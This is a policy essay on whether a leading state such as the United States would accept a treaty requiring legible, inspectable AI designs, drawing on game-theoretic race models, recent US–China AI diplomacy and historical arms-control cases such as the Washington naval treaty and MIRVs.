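The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the benefit of openness. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States built quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four of these missiles, compared with its own 40. Openness can also be dangerous, as the Space Race illustrates. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviet satellite programme was further along than Washington had thought, and President Eisenhower gave the delayed American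 programme a higher priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

Legibility differs most clearly from ordinary safety in that inspectors who read a rival's reasoning also learn how capable its systems are. If they found that the American lead was two months instead of seven, the United States might cut back on the designs that the inspectors had come to see. If they found a lead of a year, both sides could relax. Secrecy also has dangers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace.

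### Cheaper computing and shorter races

Both sides' choices also depend on the price of computing. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each competitor buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. The higher the safety tax, θ, the harder a more capable system is to make safe. The parameters α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to extra computing.

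For two identical competitors, more expensive computing improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. A competitor that doubles its computing for both purposes then lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16% if θ is 1.5, and raises them by about 19% if θ is 0.5. OpenAI's finding that more intelligent models are harder to monitor suggests that θ is positive for legibility, but nobody has measured whether it exceeds α ÷ β.

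Jensen and colleagues also examine subsidies that make computing cheaper for one side. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the favoured side can win easily and spend freely on safety, but a small one can raise the risk. When the safety tax is fairly high, helping the more productive side is usually better for safety than helping its rival, because it takes pressure off the likely winner. When the tax is low, widening the gap does more harm, because it pushes the weaker side to skimp on safety.

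American export controls also widen the gap, but by making computing scarcer for China. The model suggests they could make the United States more willing to use legible designs and China less willing. The model offers little support for the idea that a moderate advantage is always safer than none. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically at many points but did not prove them. They also note that a large subsidy might not work if states value powerful AI for its own sake, as governments surely do.

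The expected length of the race also matters. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares a short race, in which the final prize is far larger than everything earned along the way, with a long one, in which the benefits of each step matter more. Unsafe competitors move faster by a factor s but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race, everyone would be better off developing safely if the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads only if it is above 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes competitors 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, unsafe behaviour prevails even though it leaves everyone worse off.

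A small legibility tax does not remove this problem. If a legible design is 10% slower, s is about 1.11 and the thresholds are 10% and 70%. In a long race, safe strategies can win at risk levels where unsafe ones would win a short race. So a government that expects the decisive advance next year has much less reason to accept a slower design than one that expects decades of competition.

### What a large lead and a close race do

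The models differ in many details, but all of them allow a sufficiently large advantage to support restraint.

| Model | Large lead | Close race |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Leader can afford full safety | Safety falls towards zero |
| Stafford and colleagues | A very weak laggard stays out | Riskier than a gap at moderate hostility; safer than a gap if hostility is high and the laggard is capable |
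| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Leader chooses more safety | Sharp cuts in a decisive race; smaller cuts if luck matters |
| Jensen and colleagues | Safety can approach 100% | Both cut corners if the safety tax is high |
| Roussel and colleagues | Leader may pause even while the laggard races | Both race unless they fear catastrophe enough |

Stafford's result for high hostility is the main exception to the view that close races are the most dangerous, because a laggard that catches up in that model also learns to use its technology more safely. In Armstrong's model, catching up only removes the leader's margin. Copying AI methods could have either effect. A laggard that learns to build a readable model with a low legibility tax becomes safer as it catches up, while one that copies only an opaque architecture does not.

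For the running example, the most favourable prediction is that the leader adopts legible designs alone. A 10% tax sets the leader back 3.5 months, half of its seven-month lead. At e = 1, the leader would accept the whole tax and the laggard none of it, so their capabilities would be 90 and 80, the same as if the laggard secretly cheated on a treaty. At e = 0.5, the laggard would accept half the tax, making the capabilities 90 and 76, a ratio of 1.18. A treaty that both sides kept would raise the ratio to 1.25, so it would improve the relative position of a leader that intended to be careful anyway. A leader that would otherwise race at full speed would keep the same ratio but lose 10 points of capability.

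The second description may fit the United States better, because its companies compete with one another. The laggard has even less reason to adopt legible designs alone, except where the legibility tax is almost zero or the designs help its own engineers.

### Doubts about the assumptions

Most of these models have a single winner, but in *Intelligence Rising*, a simulation game about the race to advanced AI, teams often reach transformative AI at the same time, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 43 games. If several states can share the prize, losing the race by a few months matters less, so e is lower and both sides can accept more legibility.

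In the games, races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing side used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. The race models exclude this possibility, because a laggard in them can only develop faster, wait or give up. A leader that expected an attack might want to hide its progress or finish sooner. The evidence from the games rests on the recollections of three facilitators and partly reflects how they designed the game.

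Armstrong's formula also requires the leader to know the size of its lead, but estimates of the lead vary. For a design that delays development by 15 months, a leader at e = 1 would adopt 26% of full legibility if it believed it was four months ahead and 45% if it believed it was seven. A cautious government would plan for the shorter lead and adopt less legibility.

For legibility, the most important assumption in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu is a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, in which each extra bit of safety reduces capability by the same amount. Legible designs do not fit this assumption, because the first steps towards readability reduce capability only slightly, while full traceability reduces it greatly. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which states choose more safety when the trade-off is more favourable at the start. Rivals might therefore keep the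 kinds of readable reasoning that sacrifice the least capability even in a close race, and abandon only the designs that sacrifice a lot.

The trade-off can also change during the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) links the chance of a safe outcome to how long a developer waits before deploying its system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time to do safety research on the systems that exist at each stage. If legibility research works the same way, a race would keep the legibility tax high by leaving researchers less time to reduce it, and each side would have even less reason to adopt legible designs on its own.

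## When a leading state would accept

A leading state has little to lose by signing a treaty if it would adopt some legible designs anyway. If it would otherwise race, it needs something in return for the capability or secrets it gives up, and the most important thing the treaty can offer is a lower risk of disaster.

### Survival and control

A government can compare signing with racing by multiplying its chance of avoiding a catastrophe by the value of what it would control afterwards. Control here means a say in how the world uses advanced AI, and each state expects a share of it between 0 and 1. The leader signs if:

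(1 − risk with the deal) × value of its share with the deal ≥ (1 − risk without it) × value of its share without it

The following numbers are illustrative, not published results. Suppose survival is worth 1 and full control adds 4, so surviving with a share s of control is worth 1 + 4s. The leader expects a share of 0.70 in a race, as in the running example under a ratio contest with m at about 3.8. The deal carries a 10% risk of catastrophe.

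If racing carries a 40% risk, racing is worth 0.6 × 3.8 = 2.28 to the leader. The deal is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4s), where s is the leader's share. This reaches 2.28 when s is about 0.38, so the leader would give up almost half of its expected share. If racing carries only a 15% risk, racing is worth 3.23, and the leader would insist on a share of about 0.65.

The laggard, which expects 0.30 in a race, can apply the same test. Both states gain from any split between the two limits in the table.

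| Risk if both race | Smallest share the leader accepts | Largest leader's share the laggard accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.88 |

If racing is no riskier than the deal, the leader gives up nothing. If racing carries a risk above 76%, the leader would sign even a deal that left it with no control.

These limits depend much more on the risk than on how badly the leader wants to win. If full control adds 20 instead of 4, the leader's minimum share rises only from 0.65 to 0.66 at a 15% risk, and from 0.38 to 0.45 at a 40% risk. An ambitious government that fears the race may therefore be easier to persuade than a less ambitious one that thinks the race is safe.

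The size of the risk reduction also matters, since legible designs would not remove every danger. If a treaty lowered the risk only from 40% to 35%, the leader would insist on a share of 0.63.

### What the tax does to the test

In a ratio contest, an equal tax on both states leaves the leader's share at 0.70, but leaked secrets reduce it. If inspection lets the laggard improve from 80 to 90, the leader's share falls to about 0.60, and the leader signs only if it puts the risk of racing at at least about 20%.

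The tax can also make control less valuable, because the winner has weaker AI to use. Suppose the value of control falls in proportion to capability. A leader that keeps its 0.70 share then accepts a tax of up to 7.5% if racing carries a 15% risk, and up to 45% if the risk is 40%. It accepts the 10% tax in the running example once the risk reaches about 17%.

A small tax also limits the damage if the laggard cheats. The 10% tax uses up only half of a seven-month lead, but it would use up more than all of a two-month lead, and a leader only two months ahead might refuse it for that reason alone.

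### A lead that may not last

A leader that expects its rival to catch up should use the share it expects from a continued race in the test, not its share today. If it expects only 0.50, the minimum share it would accept falls from 0.65 to 0.46 at a 15% risk, and from 0.38 to 0.25 at a 40% risk. Such a leader has good reason to sign early, while its position can still get it favourable terms.

The leading state also has to ask whether the terms will last. Fearon and Powell analysed this as a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise to respect a settlement, but once it is stronger it can demand a better one. Knowing this, the declining state may fight now, while it is still strong, even though both sides would prefer a lasting settlement. Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones, because the rising state cannot offer enough today to make up for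 what its rival will lose later.

The problem is serious in AI because progress could shift power quickly. A declining leader could race harder, rather than start a war, to try to turn a temporary lead into a permanent advantage.

A rule about legible designs does little by itself to stop this, because a state that kept its unrestricted methods on file could go back to them soon after leaving the treaty. The effect of limits on chips and data centres would last longer, since a state needs months or years to build more. Inspection helps by showing the leader early that the laggard is catching up, so the two sides can renegotiate while the shift is still small.

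If the lead is growing, the laggard faces the same problem. The United States cannot easily promise China that it will never exploit an advantage that gets larger every year, and China might prefer to act before that happens.

### Fear of sabotage or war

A leader therefore has to count its rival's reaction among the risks of racing. Suppose an accident has a 15% chance of ending the race in catastrophe, and there is a separate 10% chance of a war that leaves the leader with nothing. Its chance of avoiding both is 0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%. If a deal eliminated the risk of war, the leader would accept a share of 0.56 instead of 0.65. If the deal only halved that risk, it would insist on 0.60.

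A laggard could try to exploit this by threatening an attack. A threat to sabotage data centres is more believable than a threat of ruinous war. Sabotage could delay the leader's progress and lower the share it expects from racing, though it would not destroy the leader. But threats can backfire, because a leader that responded by hiding its progress or dispersing its data centres would be harder to inspect.

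### Terms that could buy consent

Negotiators can make an agreement more attractive to the leader by protecting its share, delaying its losses or lowering the tax.

One option is to fix a ratio that keeps the leader ahead, as the naval powers did with warships in the 1920s. A ratio of computing is easier to check than a ratio of capabilities, which would be hard to measure and would penalize a state for good ideas. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a leader with 2.8 times the laggard's computing would stay seven months ahead even if both sides had equally good methods. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States now has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. In principle, a treaty could let China add many chips and let American methods leak without ending the American lead. This calculation fails if China's methods become better than American ones, and China might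 refuse to give up any hope of parity.

Phased duties would let each state see whether the other complies before it accepts a long delay. The first phase could require designs with a compute multiple of 1.2, which delays a state by 1.2 months. A later phase could raise the multiple to 2, for a delay of 4.6 months. If the laggard ignored the first phase, a leader seven months ahead would lose little of its lead before it found out. The requirement for fully traceable networks could wait until researchers make them need much less compute.

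The treaty could also let states use extra computing to make up for the tax. China is short of chips, so this allowance would help it only if the United States also permitted sales or rentals of computing for declared, legible systems. Renting has the advantage that the owner can switch off the computing if the tenant breaks the rules.

American policy is moving the other way. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes November's restrictions on rented computing as limiting what several other countries may provide to Chinese companies. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few of them while China tries to build its own. If so, China would give up little in exchange for more H200s. Access to better chips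 would be worth more to China but would also be a bigger concession.

Joint research to lower the tax should be easier to agree on. In the illustration, a leader that sees a 15% risk in racing refuses a 10% tax but accepts a 5% tax. Research that halved the tax would therefore lead it to accept, without changing the ratio between the two sides. The leader would still want to keep the research narrow, because a method that lowers the tax on legible systems may also contain ideas that improve other systems.

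The laggard can also offer concessions outside AI. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, and the United States is still trying to restore normal shipments, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, 2026). Washington might accept some loss of AI capability in exchange for reliable supplies. The two governments already discuss both subjects in related talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that their first AI dialogue took place within their trade consultations. But either side could stop such an exchange at any time.

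### Sharing discoveries with the laggard

A leader can also offer a laggard knowledge instead of money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which this sometimes works when money doesn't.

In each period of the model, two states decide whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings some ordinary benefit, and a state gains more from knowledge that its rival lacks. Enough discoveries lead to transformative AI, but nobody knows how many are needed. The state that gets there first benefits in every later period, and the other suffers a loss.

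Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. The leader is sure to win, and neither has to worry about accidents in the laggard's laboratories.

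As the gap between the two states widens, the leader gains less from a deal, because it would probably win anyway, while the laggard gains more. In one example, both accept when the leader is two discoveries ahead, but the laggard prefers to race at a gap of one, and the leader prefers to race at three or more. Stafford and Trager call this pattern, in which both states accept only at an intermediate gap, the "Goldilocks effect". It appears when discoveries come quickly, their ordinary benefits are moderate, each is unlikely to be decisive, and a lot depends on who wins.

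Higher stakes can therefore make a leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager lowered the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the laggard would have accepted a deal at any gap, but the leader always refused because losing the race was no longer bad enough to make sharing worthwhile. The gap does not always have to be moderate, though. If the ordinary benefits of research are small, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing even if it gets nothing in return.

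Cash fails for a reason that resembles the commitment problem. If the leader pays the laggard not to do research, the gap grows and the leader has less reason to keep paying. The laggard expects the payments to stop once it is too far behind to resume the race, so it resumes before then. The leader anticipates this and stops paying even earlier, so the arrangement unravels. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to resume the race remains credible, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Cash can still work when discoveries are rare, because the payments then last long enough to be worth having.

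Stafford and Trager also tested the bargain with poor monitoring. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret and hide the results until it chooses to use them. Some deals collapse, but others survive, especially if transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or severe. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

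A legibility agreement differs from this bargain because both states would keep doing research. If the leader shared one old method for each new one, the laggard would have those methods as well as its own discoveries, so the gap would shrink unless the leader shared less. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader release all research up to a certain date. A leader seven months ahead could release methods at least seven months old. The laggard would probably have worked most of them out already, but it would save some effort and avoid repeating some accidents. The leader could stop the releases if the laggard abandoned legible designs.

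We cannot use the model to determine whether seven months is the right gap, because it measures gaps in discoveries, which nobody knows how to count. But it does give a reason to doubt that the leader becomes more willing to bargain as its lead grows. A long lead makes the tax easier to bear but also makes the laggard's cooperation less valuable.

### Who needs a deal more

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed recent proposal for a bargain between the United States and China. Each government could see how the other uses its AI computing. Each could also destroy the other's chips, but would lose its own by doing so. The AI Futures Project expects China to want this bargain because the United States' larger supply of chips would otherwise compound its lead.

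A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China expects to be defeated. The critic puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and lists industries where China is ahead, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity. It is unclear whether the lead will grow, or whether eight months would be enough for the United States to dominate. Even if it were enough, Chinese leaders might not believe it. The critic finds it hard to imagine a confident, rising power accepting one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a defeat it doesn't expect.

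One of the plan's writers, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign and China would have less. The critic accepted this point.

The claim fits Stafford and Trager's result, but it depends on how each side expects the race to go. With fixed shares of 0.70 and 0.30, a treaty that lowers the risk from 15% to 10% adds 0.19 to the value of the leader's position and 0.11 to the laggard's. The leader gains more because it has more to lose. The laggard becomes more eager for a deal than the leader when it expects to decline. If China, as the laggard, expected its share to fall to 0.15 in a continued race, it would accept a share of 0.13 under the deal instead of 0.27.

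If both sides expect to do well from racing, there may be no deal unless they also see a high risk of catastrophe. Suppose the United States expects a share of 0.80 from racing and China expects 0.40, so at least one of them is wrong. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 15%, the United States insists on 0.74 and China on 0.36, which add up to more than 1. If both put it at 40%, they insist on 0.45 and 0.18, and a deal is easy even though they still disagree about who is winning.

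Public comments suggest such a disagreement exists. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. Bessent, by contrast, said in November that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. Governments have reasons to sound confident, so these statements may not match what officials believe in private.

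The critic's other main objection is that Plan A does not explain how the two governments would settle disputes. In one of the plan's scenarios, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on systems that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until both countries impose one. The critic thinks few governments would give a rival that much power over their economies without knowing how such disputes would end. The plan's writer answered that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than none, and invited better proposals.

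This objection matters a lot for a legibility treaty because developers will keep inventing architectures, and somebody will have to decide whether each one counts as legible. If the stronger side decides, the laggard cannot know what tax it is agreeing to. If a neutral panel decides, it may ban the leader's best design.

The critic also compares the threat to destroy chips with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the only sign of a dangerous advance in AI might be a judgment that experts dispute. A government might also use the threat for unrelated reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, for example, China could gain by destroying both sides' supplies. A leader with more chips has more to lose under such an arrangement, so it has a reason to prefer milder penalties, such as an end to shared research.

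Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would halt much of the race, concede that it gives up the American lead. That sacrifice makes sense for a leader that thinks racing would probably end in catastrophe, but it is a lot to ask of one that puts the risk at 15%. A legibility agreement requires less of the leader, because both sides keep building and an equal tax keeps the leader ahead, so it could appeal to governments that are worried but not desperate.

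### What Washington and Beijing say

American officials have so far treated AI safety as something they can discuss without affecting the competition. According to The Straits Times, Trump agreed to the incident channel at the September summit in Washington but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Bessent said that the understanding on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He also argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

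Trump went further in Shenzhen on November 19. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI is "almost completely good" but has bad elements that need careful management, and that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist regulation" instead, which would mean he was rejecting international rules in particular. Either version makes a binding limit on AI design look unlikely for now.

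China's public language is more favourable to joint rules, though just as vague. In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account of the talks, reported in Stan (2026), *'Always under human control'*. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump also called for more cooperation on "super intelligence" at that meeting, according to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on the right course*. Neither president is reported to have offered to let the other side inspect his country's systems.

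During Trump's visit to China in May, the two presidents agreed to hold the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session had taken place by September. The two governments did not settle on a name for the dialogue. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government an "AI Dialogue".

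The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but there seems to be no public report of the separate session their governments had planned for November. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither side has explained how their understanding on military AI will work either, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

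The choice of delegates will affect whether the talks can reach questions of design. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the United States sent technical experts to the two countries' 2024 meeting in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Delegations like these could agree on a principle such as human control, but they would struggle to agree on how to measure whether a model's reasoning is readable. Brookings also lists chip export controls and China's access to American models among the issues the dialogue has to address. Washington could offer concessions on both in exchange for legible designs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they already have tariffs and the trade truce to decide.

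## What leading powers did in earlier arms control

Earlier great powers had to decide whether to accept limits on battleships, missiles and nuclear tests. American and Chinese leaders have not yet had to make a similar decision about AI design. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that states pursue in arms control talks: disarmament, stability and advantage. A state that wants advantage will try to limit what its rival does best and protect its own strengths. A leader that accepted a legibility agreement would be doing the opposite, because the agreement would restrict the most capable designs, most of which belong to the leader.

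### Battleships in 1922

The United States and Japan planned large fleets during the First World War and kept building them afterwards, and Britain felt forced to keep up. In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that all three stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap those under construction. They would then keep their fleets at a ratio of 10 for the United States, 10 for Britain and 6 for Japan.

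The resulting treaty limited design as well as numbers. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. Britain kept the battlecruiser Hood, which at 41,200 tons exceeded the 35,000-ton limit for new capital ships.

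Britain led in ships afloat. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5. Parity reduced Britain's strength relative to the American fleet by about a third. Britain accepted because many of its ships were becoming obsolete and it expected to finish third in a race. It judged the deal by where the race would leave it, as a leader should under the acceptance test described earlier. The treaty also didn't limit the number of cruisers, which Britain needed more than the others did to protect its sea routes.

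The United States had the greatest capacity to build more ships, but it gave up an arms race it would probably have won. The public wanted disarmament, and the building programmes heavily burdened the budget. In return, the United States got immediate parity with Britain, a Japanese fleet 40% smaller than its own, and the end of Britain's alliance with Japan.

Japan had the hardest choice. Its navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and American planners broadly agreed. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, accepted 60% over his officers' protests, for the sake of the budget and good relations with Washington. In exchange, he got a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including the Philippines. As an illustration, if 70% was just enough, fighting close to home multiplied Japan's strength by about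 1.4. For 60% to be enough, the multiplier had to rise to about 1.7, and the freeze would help raise it.

Some Japanese officers also saw that the ratio restrained the United States. One was Isoroku Yamamoto, who had served at the embassy in Washington and later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, he thought American industry could outbuild Japan by much more than 5 to 3, so a fixed ratio was better for Japan than an arms race.

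The limits on capital ships lasted until the end of 1936. Competition moved to cruisers, and opponents of the treaty in the Japanese navy began to challenge it at the London conference of 1930. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. No treaty limited its battleships after 1936, and in 1937 it began building the Yamato, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

Actual breaches were much smaller. Italy began the battleship Littorio in 1934, while the treaty was still in force, and the finished ship displaced nearly 41,000 tons, about 16% over the cap. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were 10% to 20% over theirs, and several Japanese cruisers were also too heavy. British dockyard workers did not discover that one of the Italian cruisers was overweight until 1936, when it came to Gibraltar for repairs almost five years after entering service.

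These excesses are about as large as the gain from evading a 10% legibility tax, since evasion would raise a state's capability from 90 to 100. Navies could tolerate them because one overweight ship hardly changes the balance between fleets. But an AI developer can copy a forbidden model onto every chip it owns, so an excess of the same percentage could matter much more.

### Multiple warheads

In the late 1960s, the United States led in a new weapon design, the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles once it had 1,054, and MIRVs were a cheap way to add firepower. They could also overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

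*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses American archives to trace how the United States avoided a ban on MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. American flight tests of MIRVs began in August 1968. The next year Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, proposed that both sides "stop where we are", with no more launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. The agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads on each of its largest missiles, so 400 such missiles would carry 3,200 warheads, or about three for every American land-based missile.

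A ban on multiple-warhead missiles was easy to check only for a short time. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, but once a missile had passed them, nobody could tell from a distance how many warheads it carried. The United States finished testing in the summer of 1970.

President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to keep the American technological advantage and forbade Smith to present his proposal. Congress favoured a ban, however, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected Moscow to reject. It prohibited testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union replied with a ban on production and deployment but not testing. The American version would have stopped the Soviet Union from ever testing a MIRV. Under the Soviet version, the Soviet Union could have caught up in testing while the ban kept the United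 States from deploying MIRVs.

Verification was mostly a pretext, since the White House's scientific advisers and an outside committee under John McCloy had both concluded that American intelligence could check a MIRV ban without inspectors. Michael Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) quotes the memoirs of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled Kissinger joking to him that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning something that only the Americans had.

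The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of launchers but did not limit MIRVs. It allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, but American officials calculated that MIRVs would give the United States about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), briefing notes from that month, presents this as a strength of the deal, because the agreement interrupted Soviet programmes without affecting American ones.

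The advantage soon disappeared. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973, five years after the United States, and deployed them from 1974, adding about 500 warheads a year. Its missiles were also larger, and according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, a couple of hundred of them with accurate MIRVs could have destroyed America's best land-based missiles in a surprise attack. In May 1973, Kissinger asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was embarrassingly cynical. In 1974 the two sides provisionally agreed on a limit of 1,320 MIRVed launchers each, which was far too high to stop the build-up. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* reports that the two countries added 12,000 warheads in the decade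 after SALT I.

Kissinger told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without them. Krepon doubts that the consequences surprised him, since Kissinger had warned Nixon in July 1970 that Soviet MIRVs would endanger American missiles.

Other officials disagreed about whether the decision was a mistake. Krepon's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) quotes Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, who argued that MIRVs were the only feasible answer to the Soviet build-up because many members of Congress opposed more military spending. William Hyland, who had worked for Kissinger, thought the decision had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV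 ban and strict limits on missile defence, and then persuaded Moscow to agree.

A leader in AI could make the same mistake with an opaque architecture. The United States was five years ahead in testing MIRVs, but Kissinger was expressing regret just over six years after the first test. A seven-month lead would leave much less time to benefit from the advantage. The two cases are less alike in the danger they create, because MIRVs gave an advantage to whichever side struck first. Opaque AI would be similarly harmful to both sides only if its risks grew substantially once both had it.

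### Nuclear tests

A state that has already run many nuclear tests should lose less from a test ban than one that has run few. American officials were slow to accept this. In the 1950s, senior Pentagon officials and Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead, according to the National Security Archive. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state were more interested in a moratorium, partly because it would improve the country's image.

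By 1963, supporters of a nuclear test ban were arguing that it would protect the American lead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that argument in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and raised their own concern about a ban without effective verification. The treaty signed that year prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. McNamara told senators that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior" and that the treaty would keep them so, according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara’s Senate Testimony Today*.

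According to *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the government promised during the Senate debate to test intensively underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, and be ready to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union cheated. All but one of the committee's witnesses thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. The exception was Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* reported his objection that the ban would interfere with work on missile defence. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The United States lost little by the treaty because it could still test underground, which it was well equipped to do.

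The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, the Soviet Union about 700 and China 45. The United States also had an expensive programme for checking its warheads with supercomputers and laboratory experiments. If only relative standing mattered, it should have been the keenest to join. President Clinton signed the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour of the 67 needed.

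Party politics played a part, but opponents also argued that monitors might miss small secret tests, and that simulation might not keep ageing warheads reliable for decades. The American advantage in test data doesn't resolve either objection. A senator who fears that American warheads will stop working is worried about absolute capability, in the terms used earlier, and China having less data does little to ease that worry. China also signed but did not ratify, which fits the idea that a state with few tests has more to lose, though it could also have been waiting for Washington.

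American developers may similarly have more experience than Chinese ones in making models readable and monitoring them, which would lower their legibility tax. The 1999 vote suggests that this advantage would not be enough to win over legislators worried about cheating or the reliability of the restricted systems.

### When the laggard refused

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country. Under his plan, permanent members of the Security Council could not veto punishment for violations, and the United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working.

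The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Even after disarming, the Americans would know how to build a bomb and the Soviets would not. Moscow proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban and destroy the weapons and then set up controls. In December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted 10 to 0 for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

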